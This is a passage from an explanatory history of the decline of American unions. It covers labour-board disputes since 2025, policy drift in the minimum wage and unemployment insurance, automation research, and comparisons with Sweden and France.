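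Unions lost the fees almost at once. AFSCME, the public employees' union in the case, went from about 112,000 people paying fees in 2017 to about 2,200 a year later. But far fewer members left than many had predicted. The share of government workers who were union members fell only from 34.4% in 2017 to 32.9% in 2025, partly because unions had spent years preparing and states such as California and New York made it easier for them to recruit.

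### The labour board since 2025

In January 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the labour board. The law allowed removal only for neglect of duty or misconduct, and no president had dismissed a member before. Her dismissal left the board with two members, one fewer than it needs to decide cases. Hundreds of cases waited for nearly a year, according to *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (Wiessner, 2026).

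Wilcox sued and briefly got her job back, but lost on appeal in December 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in a similar case that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935, the year of the Wagner Act. In October the court declined to hear Wilcox's appeal (Kruzel 2026, *US Supreme Court will not review Trump’s firing of labor board member*).

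The case for the ruling is that someone should answer to voters for what the board does. Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, argues that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The board was also already somewhat political, since its majority has usually changed with the president. Wilcox replied that workers and employers both need a board free from political pressure. Under the old rule, members appointed by the previous president could serve out their five-year terms. A new president, whether for or against unions, can now dismiss them on the first day.

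In August 2026 the Senate approved a second term for the board's only Democrat and confirmed a new Republican member, giving Republicans a third vote. By custom the board overrules precedents only with three votes, so Wiessner expects it to undo several decisions that had helped unions organise. The board has already revived a rule that makes it harder to hold a company responsible for the staff of its contractors and franchises.

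Amazon and SpaceX have challenged the National Labor Relations Board's whole procedure as unconstitutional. In August 2025 an appeals court in New Orleans sided with SpaceX and two other companies. The ruling stopped only the board's cases against those three companies, though Haraden describes it as freezing the board's enforcement. New York and California passed laws to let state agencies hear cases the board neglected, but federal judges blocked both laws because federal law takes priority in this area.

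### Federal workers

Government workers had no rights under the Wagner Act, and Roosevelt wrote in 1937 that collective bargaining "cannot be transplanted into the public service". President Kennedy gave federal employees limited bargaining rights by executive order in 1962, and Congress put those rights into law in 1978. Federal employees still can't strike, and most can't bargain over pay.

The 1978 law lets a president exclude agencies whose main work is intelligence, investigation or national security. On 27 March 2025 Trump used this power to exclude more than 40 departments, agencies and subdivisions. Those listed in a Ninth Circuit (2025) order include the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, but also the Environmental Protection Agency and parts of the Department of Agriculture. The March exclusions and a second Trump order in August together ended bargaining for an estimated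 1 million workers (Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Begin Bucking Trump on Government Union Rights* (2025)). By number of workers, this is probably the largest single withdrawal of bargaining rights in American history.

The American Federation of Government Employees says that Trump's order used national security as a pretext for punishing unions that had opposed him (Government Executive 2026). In its summary of the order, the White House complained that some unions had "declared war" on his agenda, and the order spared most police and firefighters. A district judge agreed that the order was retaliation and blocked it. The appeals court lifted that block in February 2026 in *Am. Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Trump* (Bress and Owens 2026). It had found earlier that Trump would probably have issued the order anyway. The union points out that the ruling did not settle whether the order is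 legal (AFGE).

Judges have since disagreed about individual agencies. The director of the Bureau of Prisons had cancelled its union contract and called the union an "obstacle to progress". In September 2026 a judge ordered the bureau to restore the contract (CBS News, *Judge orders Bureau of Prisons to restore its union's collective bargaining agreement*), and the bureau has appealed (Wagner, 2026, *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*). Another judge's order to restore bargaining at the Department of Veterans Affairs is on hold. In November she accused the department of "subverting" the order, but said she could not change it during the appeal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

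Congress has come closer to reversing the orders than the courts have. In November 2025 a majority of House members signed a petition to force a vote that Republican leaders had not scheduled (Federal News Network, *House majority forces vote on bill to restore collective bargaining*, 2025). The next month the House voted 231 to 195 to restore bargaining, with 20 Republicans in favour (NationofChange, *House vote moves to undo Trump orders stripping union rights*, 2025). The Senate has not passed the bill. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and unions hope the new Congress will act (Wagner, *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights*, 2026). Trump could still veto the bill. If as many members voted as in 2025, the House would need 284 votes to override him, 53 more than the bill received.

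## How did protections weaken without being repealed?

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. Prices have risen by nearly half since then, so an hour's pay at that rate buys about 30% less, although Congress never voted to cut it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this policy drift, the weakening of a rule that stays in law while circumstances change.

Drift helps a law's opponents because blocking a bill in Washington is much easier than passing one, as Galvin and Hacker explain in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2020). A filibuster by 41 of the 100 senators is usually enough. A bill to cut the minimum wage by 30% would have faced the same obstacle and angered many voters. Blocking increases has the same effect as a cut, but voters are less likely to notice because they would have to compare their pay with what they would have earned under a bill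 that never passed. Drift can also happen unplanned, when Congress has other priorities or can't agree on how to update a law.

### The minimum wage

The federal minimum wage was worth most in 1968, when it was $1.60 an hour. The Economic Policy Institute puts that at $12.62 in 2026 prices, or about 61% of the median wage at the time. Today's $7.25 is 43% lower. Marshall Independent's *16 years with minimum wage falling further behind cost of living* (2025) uses the government's inflation calculator and gets $15.09 in 2025 prices, which would make the fall 52%. The calculator relies on the official price index as first published, which exaggerated housing costs in the 1970s. The institute's *Real value of the minimum wage* uses revised indexes for those years, so its estimate is better. Fortune (2026) reports that the federal minimum is now worth less than at any time in 70 years.

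Many states have set minimum wages above the federal rate of $7.25. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that the minimum wage in the average American's area rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13, an increase of 8% after inflation. Only about 1% of hourly workers earn as little as $7.25, so it is not typical low pay. But the average combines large gains in some states with a 30% loss after inflation in the roughly 20 that still use the federal rate. One purpose of the 1938 law was to set a floor in the states least likely to set their own.

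Opponents of raising the federal minimum wage argue that one figure can't suit both Mississippi and Massachusetts. They haven't always needed a filibuster to block an increase. In 2021 a majority of senators, including eight members of the Democratic caucus, voted against a $15 minimum, which got only 42 votes. Congress hasn't agreed on a smaller increase since.

### Unemployment insurance

Employers pay unemployment tax only on the first part of each worker's yearly wages, called the taxable wage base. In 1940 the base was $3,000, which covered more than 90% of wages. The Century Foundation puts the original base at more than $55,000 in 2021 prices. The federal minimum base has been $7,000 since 1983 (EY (2026)). Most states set a higher one, but California, Florida, Arkansas and Tennessee have stayed at $7,000. Employers in those four states pay tax on half of a $14,000 salary and a twentieth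 of a $140,000 salary.

*Back to the base-ics* (Raderman, 2026) compares states that index the base to average wages with states that leave it to the legislature or adjust it when the unemployment fund runs low.

| How the state sets its taxable wage base | Share of wages taxed, 2000 | Share of wages taxed, 2023 | Average benefit as share of average wage, 2000 | Average benefit as share of average wage, 2023 |
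|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed to wages | 52.5% | 53.2% | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| Adjusted when the fund runs low | 29.3% | 18.7% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Left to the legislature | 29.3% | 20.8% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Politicians' support for unemployment insurance probably doesn't fully explain which states index the taxable wage base. Indexed states had higher benefits to begin with, which may reflect such support, but Montana and Oklahoma index the base and California doesn't. California has charged employers its highest schedule of tax rates for two decades and still had to borrow from the federal government in the last two recessions.

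Shortages of money then led states to cut benefits openly. After the recession of 2007–09, nine states reduced how many weeks they paid benefits, and officials in five of them told government auditors that refilling the fund was a main reason. The strictest states now stop payments after fewer than 13 weeks, which is less than most states offered in the 1930s.

The share of unemployed people who receive benefits has also fallen. It was around 50% in the 1950s and 40% in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the US Department of Labor's *Regular Program Insured Unemployment as a Percent of Total Unemployment*. *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) finds that in the median state it was between 30% and 40% from the 1980s to 2009, and 23% in 2024. Across states, the share ranges from about 9% in Kentucky to nearly 59% in Minnesota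 (NELP, 2025).

Drift explains only part of this fall. Some states passed laws to cut the number of weeks of benefits. More people now stay out of work long enough for their benefits to run out, and some who qualify don't apply because the process is too much trouble. The measure also counts people who quit their jobs, most of whom never qualified. Whatever the cause, someone who can't get benefits has a worse outside option.

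### Breaking the Wagner Act

The Wagner Act weakened as more employers found that they could afford to break it. Its penalties were weak from the start, though inflation could do little to erode them because the Act contains few sums of money. Congress has made no major change to it since 1959, and a 1978 bill to raise the penalties failed. An employer who illegally fires a union supporter still pays no fine, only the lost wages minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere. Suppose a company fires an organiser who earned $40,000 a year, and the labour board orders it to take her back two years later. If she found another job at $35,000, the company owes her $10,000, and the union campaign may be long over by then.

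McNicholas, Poydock and colleagues (2019), in *Unlawful*, matched 3,620 election petitions from 2016 and 2017 with complaints to the labour board. Employers faced at least one charge of breaking the law in 41.5% of these cases, and a charge of illegally firing someone in 19.9%. They faced at least one charge in 54.4% of completed elections with more than 60 eligible workers.

These are accusations, and the board's staff typically find merit in fewer than half of charges. The researchers matched charges to elections by the employer's name, city and state, so some charges may have had nothing to do with the election. But many workers never report a violation. The Economic Policy Institute, which published the study, later retracted a newer estimate because of errors in the data. Its notice, *EPI retracts fact sheet on employer violations in union elections*, refers readers to the earlier research.

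Enforcement has weakened further under the second Trump administration. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reports that the board dismissed 34.7% of unions' charges against employers between January 2025 and April 2026, up from about 20% in 2024. More than 150 of the board's staff left in 2025, and it hired eight people.

Much of what employers do against unions is legal. McNicholas and colleagues estimate that employers spend about $340 million a year on consultants, who often charge at least $2,500 a day to help managers persuade workers to vote no. The true figure is probably higher because the disclosure rules have gaps. Employers reasonably reply that workers should hear the case against a union before they vote, but that doesn't justify threatening or firing people.

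### Waiting for a first contract

When a union wins an election, the employer has to negotiate but doesn't have to agree to anything. New unions take 463 days on average to get a first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). Glenn Spencer of the US Chamber of Commerce objects that a few very long negotiations inflate this average, and says the median is about 374 days.

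The median is a better guide to the typical contract. But Bloomberg Law's original calculation used 391 signed contracts, so it left out every union that never got one. In another study, cited by the Economic Policy Institute, 43% of new unions still had no contract after two years. Starbucks workers in Buffalo unionised in late 2021 and Amazon warehouse workers on Staten Island in spring 2022, and neither group had a contract by June 2026. Delay helps employers because many workers who voted for the union will leave, and after a year those who remain can petition for a vote to remove it.

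In June 2026 the House passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act by 230 votes to 193, with support from 20 Republicans (NPR, *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans*, 2026). If there is no deal after 90 days, the bill would let federal mediators step in, and then an arbitrator if mediation fails. Employers object that an arbitrator could impose terms they can't afford. The bill was still pending in the Senate in late July (Vafai, *Employers Stall Labor Contracts for Years. A New Bill Could Change That*, 2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

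### Contractors and gig workers

The Wagner Act, the minimum wage and unemployment insurance generally protect employees but not independent contractors, who in law run their own businesses. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that newspaper sellers could count as employees under the Wagner Act, and in 1947 Congress responded by excluding contractors in the Taft-Hartley Act. That exclusion was deliberate, but protections later weakened without a change in the law, as companies built new kinds of business around the exclusion.

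Uber and similar companies treat their drivers as contractors. The labour board decides whether workers are contractors largely by asking who controls the work. Drivers own their cars and choose their hours, but the company sets the fares and can shut a driver out of the app. In 2019 the board's general counsel concluded that Uber drivers were contractors.

Other firms misclassify workers, calling them contractors when existing law makes them employees. This lets the firms avoid overtime pay, unemployment tax and the employer's half of the Social Security tax. The consultancy Planmatics told the Labor Department in 2000 that state auditors had found misclassified workers at 10% to 30% of the firms they checked.

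Contracting matters a great deal to drivers, but it can't explain much of the decline in union density. In Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, 6.7% of workers were independent contractors in their main job in 1995, and 7.4% were in 2023. About 80% of these contractors said in 2023 that they preferred to work this way. Exclusion from the federal Act also has one advantage for gig workers, because states can write their own bargaining laws for workers it doesn't cover. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 gave ride-hailing drivers a way to unionise while remaining contractors.

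### Did workers stop wanting unions?

Unions may have shrunk because fewer people wanted them. The economists Henry Farber and Alan Krueger concluded in the early 1990s that falling demand explained almost all of the decline in union membership between 1977 and 1991. Non-union workers had become more satisfied with their jobs and less convinced that a union could improve them.

Demand for unions has risen since then. McNicholas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the economist Thomas Kochan and others, in which 48% of non-union workers said they would vote for a union, up from about 32% in a similar survey in 1995. If all existing members would vote for one too, the share of employees who wanted a union rose from about 42% to 54% over that period, while union density fell from 15% to 11%.

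Supporting a union in a survey is easier than supporting one after hearing the employer's arguments or with a job at risk, but that was equally true in 1995, so it doesn't explain the increase in support since then. Falling demand for unions may account for much of their decline up to the early 1990s, but employers' resistance and weak law better explain what has happened since.

Some economists have suggested that employment laws took over the unions' role. States have passed more and more of these laws since the 1960s, giving workers without a union some of the protections that members get from a contract. Galvin and Hacker agree that the laws spread as unions shrank, but see them mainly as a way around the deadlock in Congress. Federal law stops states from strengthening bargaining rights for most private-sector workers, so advocates campaigned for minimum standards instead. These standards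 help individuals who know their rights and have time to pursue them, but they don't give workers a say in how a company is run. If workers had seen the standards as a replacement for unions, support for unions should have fallen as the standards spread.

### Rules that update themselves

Old-age pensions used to lose value to inflation too. Congress left the benefit formula largely unchanged through the inflation of the 1940s, then raised pensions by about 77% in 1950. In 1972 it tied them to prices, with the first automatic increase due in 1975. Some conservatives supported this because Congress had been granting larger increases before elections. Someone who received $1,000 a month in 2009 gets about $1,470 in 2026, without Congress having to vote on any of the increases.

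Congress also indexed the taxable wage base for Social Security, which in 1940 was the same as the base for unemployment insurance. By 2025 the Social Security base was $176,100, about 25 times the federal minimum base for unemployment insurance.

Indexing has its own problems. The 1972 formula counted inflation twice for future pensioners, and Congress corrected it in 1977. Automatic increases also don't guarantee that there will be money to fund them. Official projections show the pension fund running out in the early 2030s, after which benefits would have to fall by roughly a fifth unless Congress acts. An index also preserves whatever level it starts from. New York will soon tie its unemployment tax base to wages, but at only 16% of the average, which Raderman fears will be too little in a recession.

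A minimum wage linked to prices keeps its buying power but falls behind other people's pay as the country gets richer. One linked to the median wage gives low-paid workers a share of that growth, so it better fits the aim of spreading the gains from new machines.

Laws without dollar figures need other safeguards. An employer who stalls over a first contract now keeps the old terms. Under the Faster Labor Contracts Act, stalling would lead to arbitration, so it would no longer be the employer's safest choice. Lawmakers can also base protection on who sets the worker's pay and can end the work, instead of on what the contract calls the worker. And they can let states go further than federal law. This limited the damage from drift in the minimum wage, but federal law doesn't allow it for most bargaining rights.

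In *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock*, Hacker (2021) advises reformers to choose policies that build their own political support. Social Security did this by paying benefits to tens of millions of people who would notice a cut. But popularity alone isn't enough. Voters in several conservative states have raised their own minimum wage while the federal one lost value. Automatic updating protects a rule better, but it also makes mistakes harder to fix, because any change to the rule must then get past the filibuster.

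## Did technology itself weaken the unions?

Technology may have contributed to the decline of American unions, along with hostile employers and a deadlocked Congress. Dinlersoz and Greenwood (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Unions in the U.S.*, argue that technology drove both the unions' rise and their fall. By their figures, union density in private industry rose from about 7% in 1900 to nearly 40% in the mid-1950s, then fell back to about 7% by 2000. Over the same period, the share of income going to the best-paid tenth of workers fell from 41% to 31%, then rose back to 41%.

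### Mass production and computers

In a sample of Detroit metal workshops in 1891, 39% of the workers were skilled mechanics, who fitted parts together by hand. At Ford in 1913, the year its moving assembly line started, 2% of the workers were mechanics or sub-foremen, and about half did routine machine work. Dinlersoz and Greenwood argue that routine machine workers were easier to organise because they were so alike that one wage could suit them all.

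Computers then reversed the trend. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape. Such machines spread once computers became cheaper in the 1960s, and factories and offices needed fewer of the workers unions had recruited.

In Dinlersoz and Greenwood's model, the mix of workers that firms hire depends on technology and relative pay:

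skilled workers ÷ unskilled workers = [T × (unskilled wage ÷ skilled wage)]^1.4

T is higher when technology favours skilled workers. The assembly line lowered it and computers raised it. If T falls by a quarter and wages stay the same, firms want about a third fewer skilled workers for each unskilled one.

The model has one union, which recruits only unskilled workers and sets a single wage for them. It organises the most productive firms first, because they can afford the highest wages. If it asks for a higher wage, it loses some firms that couldn't survive paying it. Recruiting gets more expensive as the union grows, and members' dues cover the cost. When unskilled labour becomes more productive, more firms can afford the union wage, so the union can grow without accepting lower pay.

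Dinlersoz and Greenwood's model closely reproduces the rise and fall of unions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the path of technology to match union membership and inequality in 1910, 1955 and 2000, then drew a smooth curve through those years. The required change in technology is modest, which counts in their favour.

The timing of the unions' rise is a bigger problem for the technological explanation. Mass production spread through American industry in the 1920s, while unions were shrinking. Membership grew rapidly only after the Wagner Act and during the Second World War. The Korean War also brought a surge of factory work, but without the same government support for unions, it did not produce similar growth. Dinlersoz and Greenwood accept that labour law helped cause the rapid growth of the 1930s and 1940s. Mass production probably created the workforce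 that industrial unions needed, but employers could keep those unions out until the law changed.

Dinlersoz and Greenwood have more direct evidence about the decline. They compared 59 industries between 1983 and 1999, using the falling price of equipment and software as a sign of new technology. A 10% fall in that price went with a 2% to 4% fall in union density. On these estimates, technology alone would have reduced density in the average industry from 23% to between 18% and 19%. Density actually fell to about 15%, so technology would account for about half of the drop. But the comparison doesn't control for employers' resistance or weaker enforcement of labour law, so some of the decline attributed to technology may be due to them.

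### When skilled workers leave

*Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante, 2001) argues that new technology can make skilled workers less willing to support a union by raising what they could earn without it. A union usually narrows the pay gap between its skilled and unskilled members, and the skilled members accept this as long as they still earn more than they would without the union.

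These invented figures show how:

| Hourly pay | Skilled | Unskilled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology, no union | $28 | $18 | $10 |
| Old technology, union | $29 | $22 | $7 |
| New technology, no union | $34 | $18 | $16 |

With the old technology, both groups gain from the union. Once skilled workers can earn $34 elsewhere, they stop supporting it and it collapses. The pay gap then grows from $7 to $16. Technology would have widened the gap by $6 even without a union, and the loss of the union adds the other $3. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore think the decline of unions amplified inequality but did not start it.

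Skilled workers have often resisted this levelling, as they did at General Motors in the early 1950s. New York's subway motormen once left their union for a time and struck for a wider pay gap. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that skilled workers may leave a union earlier than is best for society. If the union encourages training or protects members against bad luck, its collapse harms unskilled workers, and skilled workers have no reason to consider that harm when they decide to leave.

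As evidence, they point out that American pay gaps began to widen in the early 1970s, before the sharpest fall in union density. But private-sector density had been falling since the 1950s, when pay gaps were fairly stable, so something else must have started the decline.

The theory also fits poorly with the evidence on who stayed in unions. If skilled workers had been the first to leave, union members should have become less educated relative to other people. Instead, Farber and colleagues found that union households caught up with others in schooling between the 1960s and about 2000. The growth of public-sector unions, which have many graduate members, explains only part of this. Most of the change remains when the researchers exclude households with anyone working in government or manufacturing.

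Dodini, Lovenheim and Willén (2025), in *The Changing Skill Content of Private-Sector Union Coverage*, looked at jobs instead of people. Private-sector union jobs now need more non-routine mental skill than they used to, and the gap with non-union jobs has grown. Most of the change came from shifts in which occupations were unionised, not from changes within each occupation. This fits Dinlersoz and Greenwood's account better, because unions whose least skilled jobs disappear will be left with members who are more skilled on average. But Dodini and colleagues also find that union jobs now need more routine skill relative to non-union jobs, which one would not expect if machines had simply removed routine union work.

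### Automation and the wage structure

The best-known estimate of what automation did to American pay comes from Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth, and compared how much each group's wages changed between 1980 and 2016. For each group they estimated how much of its work machines had taken over. In simplified form, each industry contributes:

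task displacement = share of the group's pay earned in the industry × its concentration in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labour share from automation

Suppose a group earns 40% of its pay in car-making, and its car workers are 1.5 times as likely as the average car worker to have routine jobs. If automation reduces the industry's labour share by 20%, the group's displacement from car-making is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20%, or 12%. The group's total displacement is the sum of these figures across all industries.

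Wages grew much more slowly in groups with more displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in wage differences between the 500 groups. This estimate leaves out the widening gaps between people of the same age, sex and education, and most of the rise in incomes at the very top, so it doesn't mean that automation caused 50% to 70% of the overall rise in inequality.

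The labour share is a questionable measure of automation because weaker unions can also reduce it. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated their analysis using only the part of the fall associated with robots, specialised software and other automation equipment. They also controlled for the decline of unions, and the link between displacement and wages remained. These checks make it unlikely that they merely mistook weaker unions for automation. The checks do less to rule out the possibility that weaker unions changed which machines employers bought or how employers used them.

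### The case for power

Bivens and Zipperer apply their criticism of competitive models to graduates' pay. Economists can count graduates and measure how much more they earn than other workers, but they can't directly observe the demand for graduates. If the number of graduates rises and their pay advantage still grows, a competitive model implies that demand for them must have risen. But the advantage may instead have grown because workers without degrees lost bargaining power.

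Employers may have power over wages for several reasons. Changing jobs can mean a longer commute, new childcare and different health insurance, so an employer can pay somewhat less than a worker is worth without losing everyone. Employers can also get people to work hard either by monitoring them closely or by paying them enough that they would hate to lose the job. Cheaper monitoring makes it easier for employers to choose monitoring over higher wages.

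Their criticism is strong against studies that infer technological change from wages, but much weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo, who also use data on actual machines. It also doesn't establish Bivens and Zipperer's view that technology is largely neutral. In the invented warehouse at the start of this history, robots reduced the value of hiring one more packer even though nobody's bargaining power had changed.

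The economists Stansbury and Summers make the most ambitious version of the argument from power in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*. They estimate labour rents, the extra pay that workers get because they share in their employer's profits. In the earlier wage formula, these rents are b(y − r), the worker's share of the gain from working together. Nobody can observe the rents, so they add up the extra pay that union members, workers at large companies and workers in high-paying industries get compared with similar people elsewhere.

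On this measure, labour rents fell from 12% of net output in American non-financial companies in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s. That is enough to explain the whole fall in the labour share in those companies. The labour share also fell more in industries that lost more of these rents.

Stansbury and Summers were arguing mainly against economists who blame the growing market power of large companies. Rising monopoly power would also increase profits and reduce the labour share. But a loss of worker power fits two facts that rising monopoly power wouldn't obviously explain: the extra pay at large companies shrank, and unemployment could fall very low before the pandemic without setting off inflation.

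Stansbury and Summers's estimate is stronger evidence that workers lost rents than of why they lost them. Some of the extra pay at large companies may reflect ability that surveys don't record. Foreign competition can also wipe out the profits that workers used to share, even if their bargaining power hasn't changed. Stansbury and Summers accept this, and they agree that better monitoring technology could have pushed pay towards workers' outside options. They also find that the lost rents made up a much larger share of pay for workers without degrees than for graduates. Many of these workers also did the routine jobs that Acemoglu and Restrepo say machines took over, so the two estimates partly cover the same losses.

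### Shrinking industries or shrinking unions?

Technology and trade could have weakened unions by moving jobs from unionised factories to non-union offices and shops. Economists test this by separating the fall in union density that comes from the shrinking of unionised industries from the fall that comes from declining density within each industry.

Suppose manufacturing has 40% of jobs and a union density of 50%, while services have the other 60% and a density of 10%. Overall density is 26%. Some years later, manufacturing has 20% of jobs and a density of 20%, services have the other 80% and a density of 5%, and overall density is 8%. If only the mix of jobs had changed, density would have fallen by 8 percentage points. At the later densities, the same change in the mix lowers overall density by only 3 points. The decline in manufacturing's share of jobs therefore explains between 17% and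 44% of the fall, depending on which densities the researcher uses.

Despite this uncertainty, most studies find that the fall within industries was larger than the effect of jobs moving between them. The Hamilton Project (2019), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, finds that most of the decline in union membership took place within industries and within states, and that the relative decline of manufacturing employment did not drive it. Within manufacturing, union density fell from 38.9% in 1973 to 9.6% in 2012, according to Dinlersoz and Greenwood. *Accounting for the Decline in Private Sector Unionization* attributes almost all of the fall in the 1980s to non-union jobs growing faster than union jobs in the same sector.

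These calculations may understate the effect of a changing economy, because unions have to keep organising new workplaces to replace those that close. If new workplaces open mostly in sectors where organising is hard, union density will fall later even in sectors that aren't shrinking. Schaller (2023) therefore looked at union elections, and attributes about 40% of the decline in elections to shifts between and within sectors.

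Stansbury and Summers add that from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, union density fell by almost the same proportion in sectors with very different exposure to technology, trade and deregulation. That is hard to explain if any one of these was the main cause. Density may have fallen for different reasons in different sectors, but a shared cause, such as labour law or employers' tactics, is a simpler explanation.

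The Cato Institute accepts that the decline took place across the economy but concludes that unions became a liability for companies as the economy became more open and competitive. If so, non-union companies would grow at the expense of unionised ones in every industry, with no help from politicians. The accounting studies can't rule this out, because they measure where union density fell, not why. But most large American companies didn't rely on competition alone, and also fought unions far harder than before.

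Trade had a smaller effect than the history of the car industry might suggest. Union density fell by similar proportions in industries that compete with imports and industries that don't. Within manufacturing, the industries where workers lost most of their extra pay were not those where import competition grew most. The political scientist John Ahlquist and the economist Mitch Downey found that Chinese imports explain only a small part of the fall in density within manufacturing after 1990. Imports raised density outside manufacturing, because women who might have worked in factories took jobs in hospitals and schools, where unions were stronger.

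Trade may still have made other losses worse. *Trade Union Decline, Deindustrialization, and Rising Income Inequality in the United States* reports that between 1947 and 2015, union decline went with a larger rise in inequality when industry was also shrinking and routine factory work was moving abroad. The paper uses national figures over time from a single country, so it can't establish much about cause.

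### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose a union member earns $28 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine could do the job for $25 an hour. The employer saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, and the worker loses $8. The employer would have kept the worker at $22. The $8 is both a loss of labour rents, as Stansbury and Summers would count it, and an effect of automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo would count it.

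The example also shows how automation can be profitable but wasteful. The machine costs $25 an hour and replaces someone whose time is worth $20 elsewhere, so the country is $5 an hour worse off. In a later paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo drop their earlier assumption that labour markets are competitive and find that automation did tend to target jobs with such extra pay. They attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that to the loss of this extra pay. They estimate that this loss offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains.

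Dinlersoz and Greenwood found that occupations with union density 10 points higher in 1983 had employment growth about 16 points lower by 2002. This gives critics of unions a serious argument, since high union wages may have encouraged employers to replace workers with machines. But those jobs may simply have been easier to automate.

Weak unions can also lead to more automation. Without a strong union, an employer can install a machine without giving notice, retraining anyone or sharing the savings, which makes the machine more profitable. On the East Coast docks, an employer has to bargain over staffing first. When automation removes union jobs, the smaller union has less power to bargain over the next machine. A study that starts in the middle of this cycle can easily attribute the whole decline of unions to whichever cause it measures better.

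The best way to separate the causes is to find cases where one changed and the other didn't. Right-to-work laws come close, because passing one doesn't immediately change a state's technology. The recent laws reduced union density, so law clearly matters. To test the role of technology, researchers would need to compare jobs and pay after similar workplaces with strong and weak unions adopted the same machine. Workers with strong unions should gain from the machine if technology is as neutral as Bivens and Zipperer believe, but a union should make little difference if the machine itself determines the outcome. Nobody has run this test on a large scale because few sources record machines, union contracts and wages together.

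On present evidence, automation explains much of the widening in pay gaps between groups of workers, but less of the decline of unions. It probably caused much of that decline in manufacturing, but unions declined at similar rates in sectors that computers changed in very different ways. Employers' resistance and weak labour law fit that pattern better, and they also fit the comparison with other rich countries, most of which adopted the same technology without losing union members nearly as fast.

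## Why did unions keep more power in some countries than in others?

Other rich countries bought the same computers and robots as the United States after 1980 but had different labour laws. The rounded figures below, based mainly on OECD data, show union density and bargaining coverage (the share of employees whose pay and conditions come under a collective agreement) in five of them. The 1980 figures for Germany are for West Germany.

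| | Density, about 1980 | Density, now | Coverage, about 1980 | Coverage, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 10% | 26% | 11% |
| Britain | 50% | 22% | 70% | 40% |
| Germany | 35% | 15% | 85% | 49% |
| Sweden | 78% | 65% | 85% | 88% |
| France | 18% | 10% | 80% | 98% |

The fall in American union membership since 1980 isn't unusual. The share of employees who belong to a union also fell by more than half in Britain and Germany. Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, it fell from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2024, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. This suggests that some of the pressure on unions was common to all these countries, and technology is a reasonable candidate. The share of employees covered by collective agreements varied far more between countries than membership did.

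The share of workers who belong to a union is about as low in France as in the United States, yet union agreements cover almost all workers in France. France uses sectoral bargaining, which sets pay and conditions for a whole industry instead of one employer, and the labour ministry usually extends each agreement to firms that didn't sign it. The OECD finds that coverage has stayed high only in countries with sectoral agreements.

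Sectoral bargaining also gives an employer less reason to fight a union. An American company that keeps the union out can undercut a unionised rival, but a French company must pay the industry's minimum rates with or without a union. The system needs employers to organise as well as workers, and employers' associations have kept their membership better than unions have. Their member firms employ about 55% of private-sector workers in the OECD, down from 59% in the 1980s.

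However, bargaining coverage can overstate what unions achieve. The minimum rates in some French agreements are below the legal minimum wage, so they give the lowest-paid workers nothing extra.

### Sweden's bargain

Sweden had some of the worst industrial conflict in Europe in the 1920s, and in 1931 soldiers shot five people dead during a strikers' march at Ådalen. In 1938 LO, the confederation of blue-collar unions, and SAF, the employers' confederation, signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden. It required negotiation before a strike or lockout and limited industrial action that harmed outsiders. Employers kept the right to direct the work. Westerberg (2022) explains in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* that the accord left the two sides to regulate the labour market largely without politicians. They also set wages centrally from the 1950s.

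Two LO economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, designed a policy around this system in 1951. Workers would get equal pay for equal work, whatever their employer could afford. Suppose one factory can pay 30 kronor an hour and another only 20. If each bargained separately, the wages might be 28 and 19. A central agreement sets 24 for both, so the weaker factory has to become more productive or close. The stronger one saves 4 kronor an hour on each worker and can expand. The state retrains people who lose their jobs and helps them move to where firms are hiring. It also keeps taxes high enough to restrain demand, so that weak firms can't survive by raising prices.

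Critics of unions argue that employers invest less if they must share the returns with their workers. The Rehn-Meidner model largely avoided this problem, because a factory that bought a better machine still paid the common wage and kept the gain. Workers also had less to fear from machines under the model, because they could expect help finding another job, though not keeping the old one. Westerberg notes that SAF didn't object, since uniform wages stopped its members from bidding against each other for staff.

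Pay gaps among blue-collar workers narrowed sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, but many people had to leave home to find work. People in the north joked that the labour market board's initials, AMS, stood for "alla måste söderut", or "everyone must go south". Wages also did not stay as uniform as the model required, because profitable firms that were short of workers paid extra locally. This used up some of their high profits.

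### Unemployment insurance through the union

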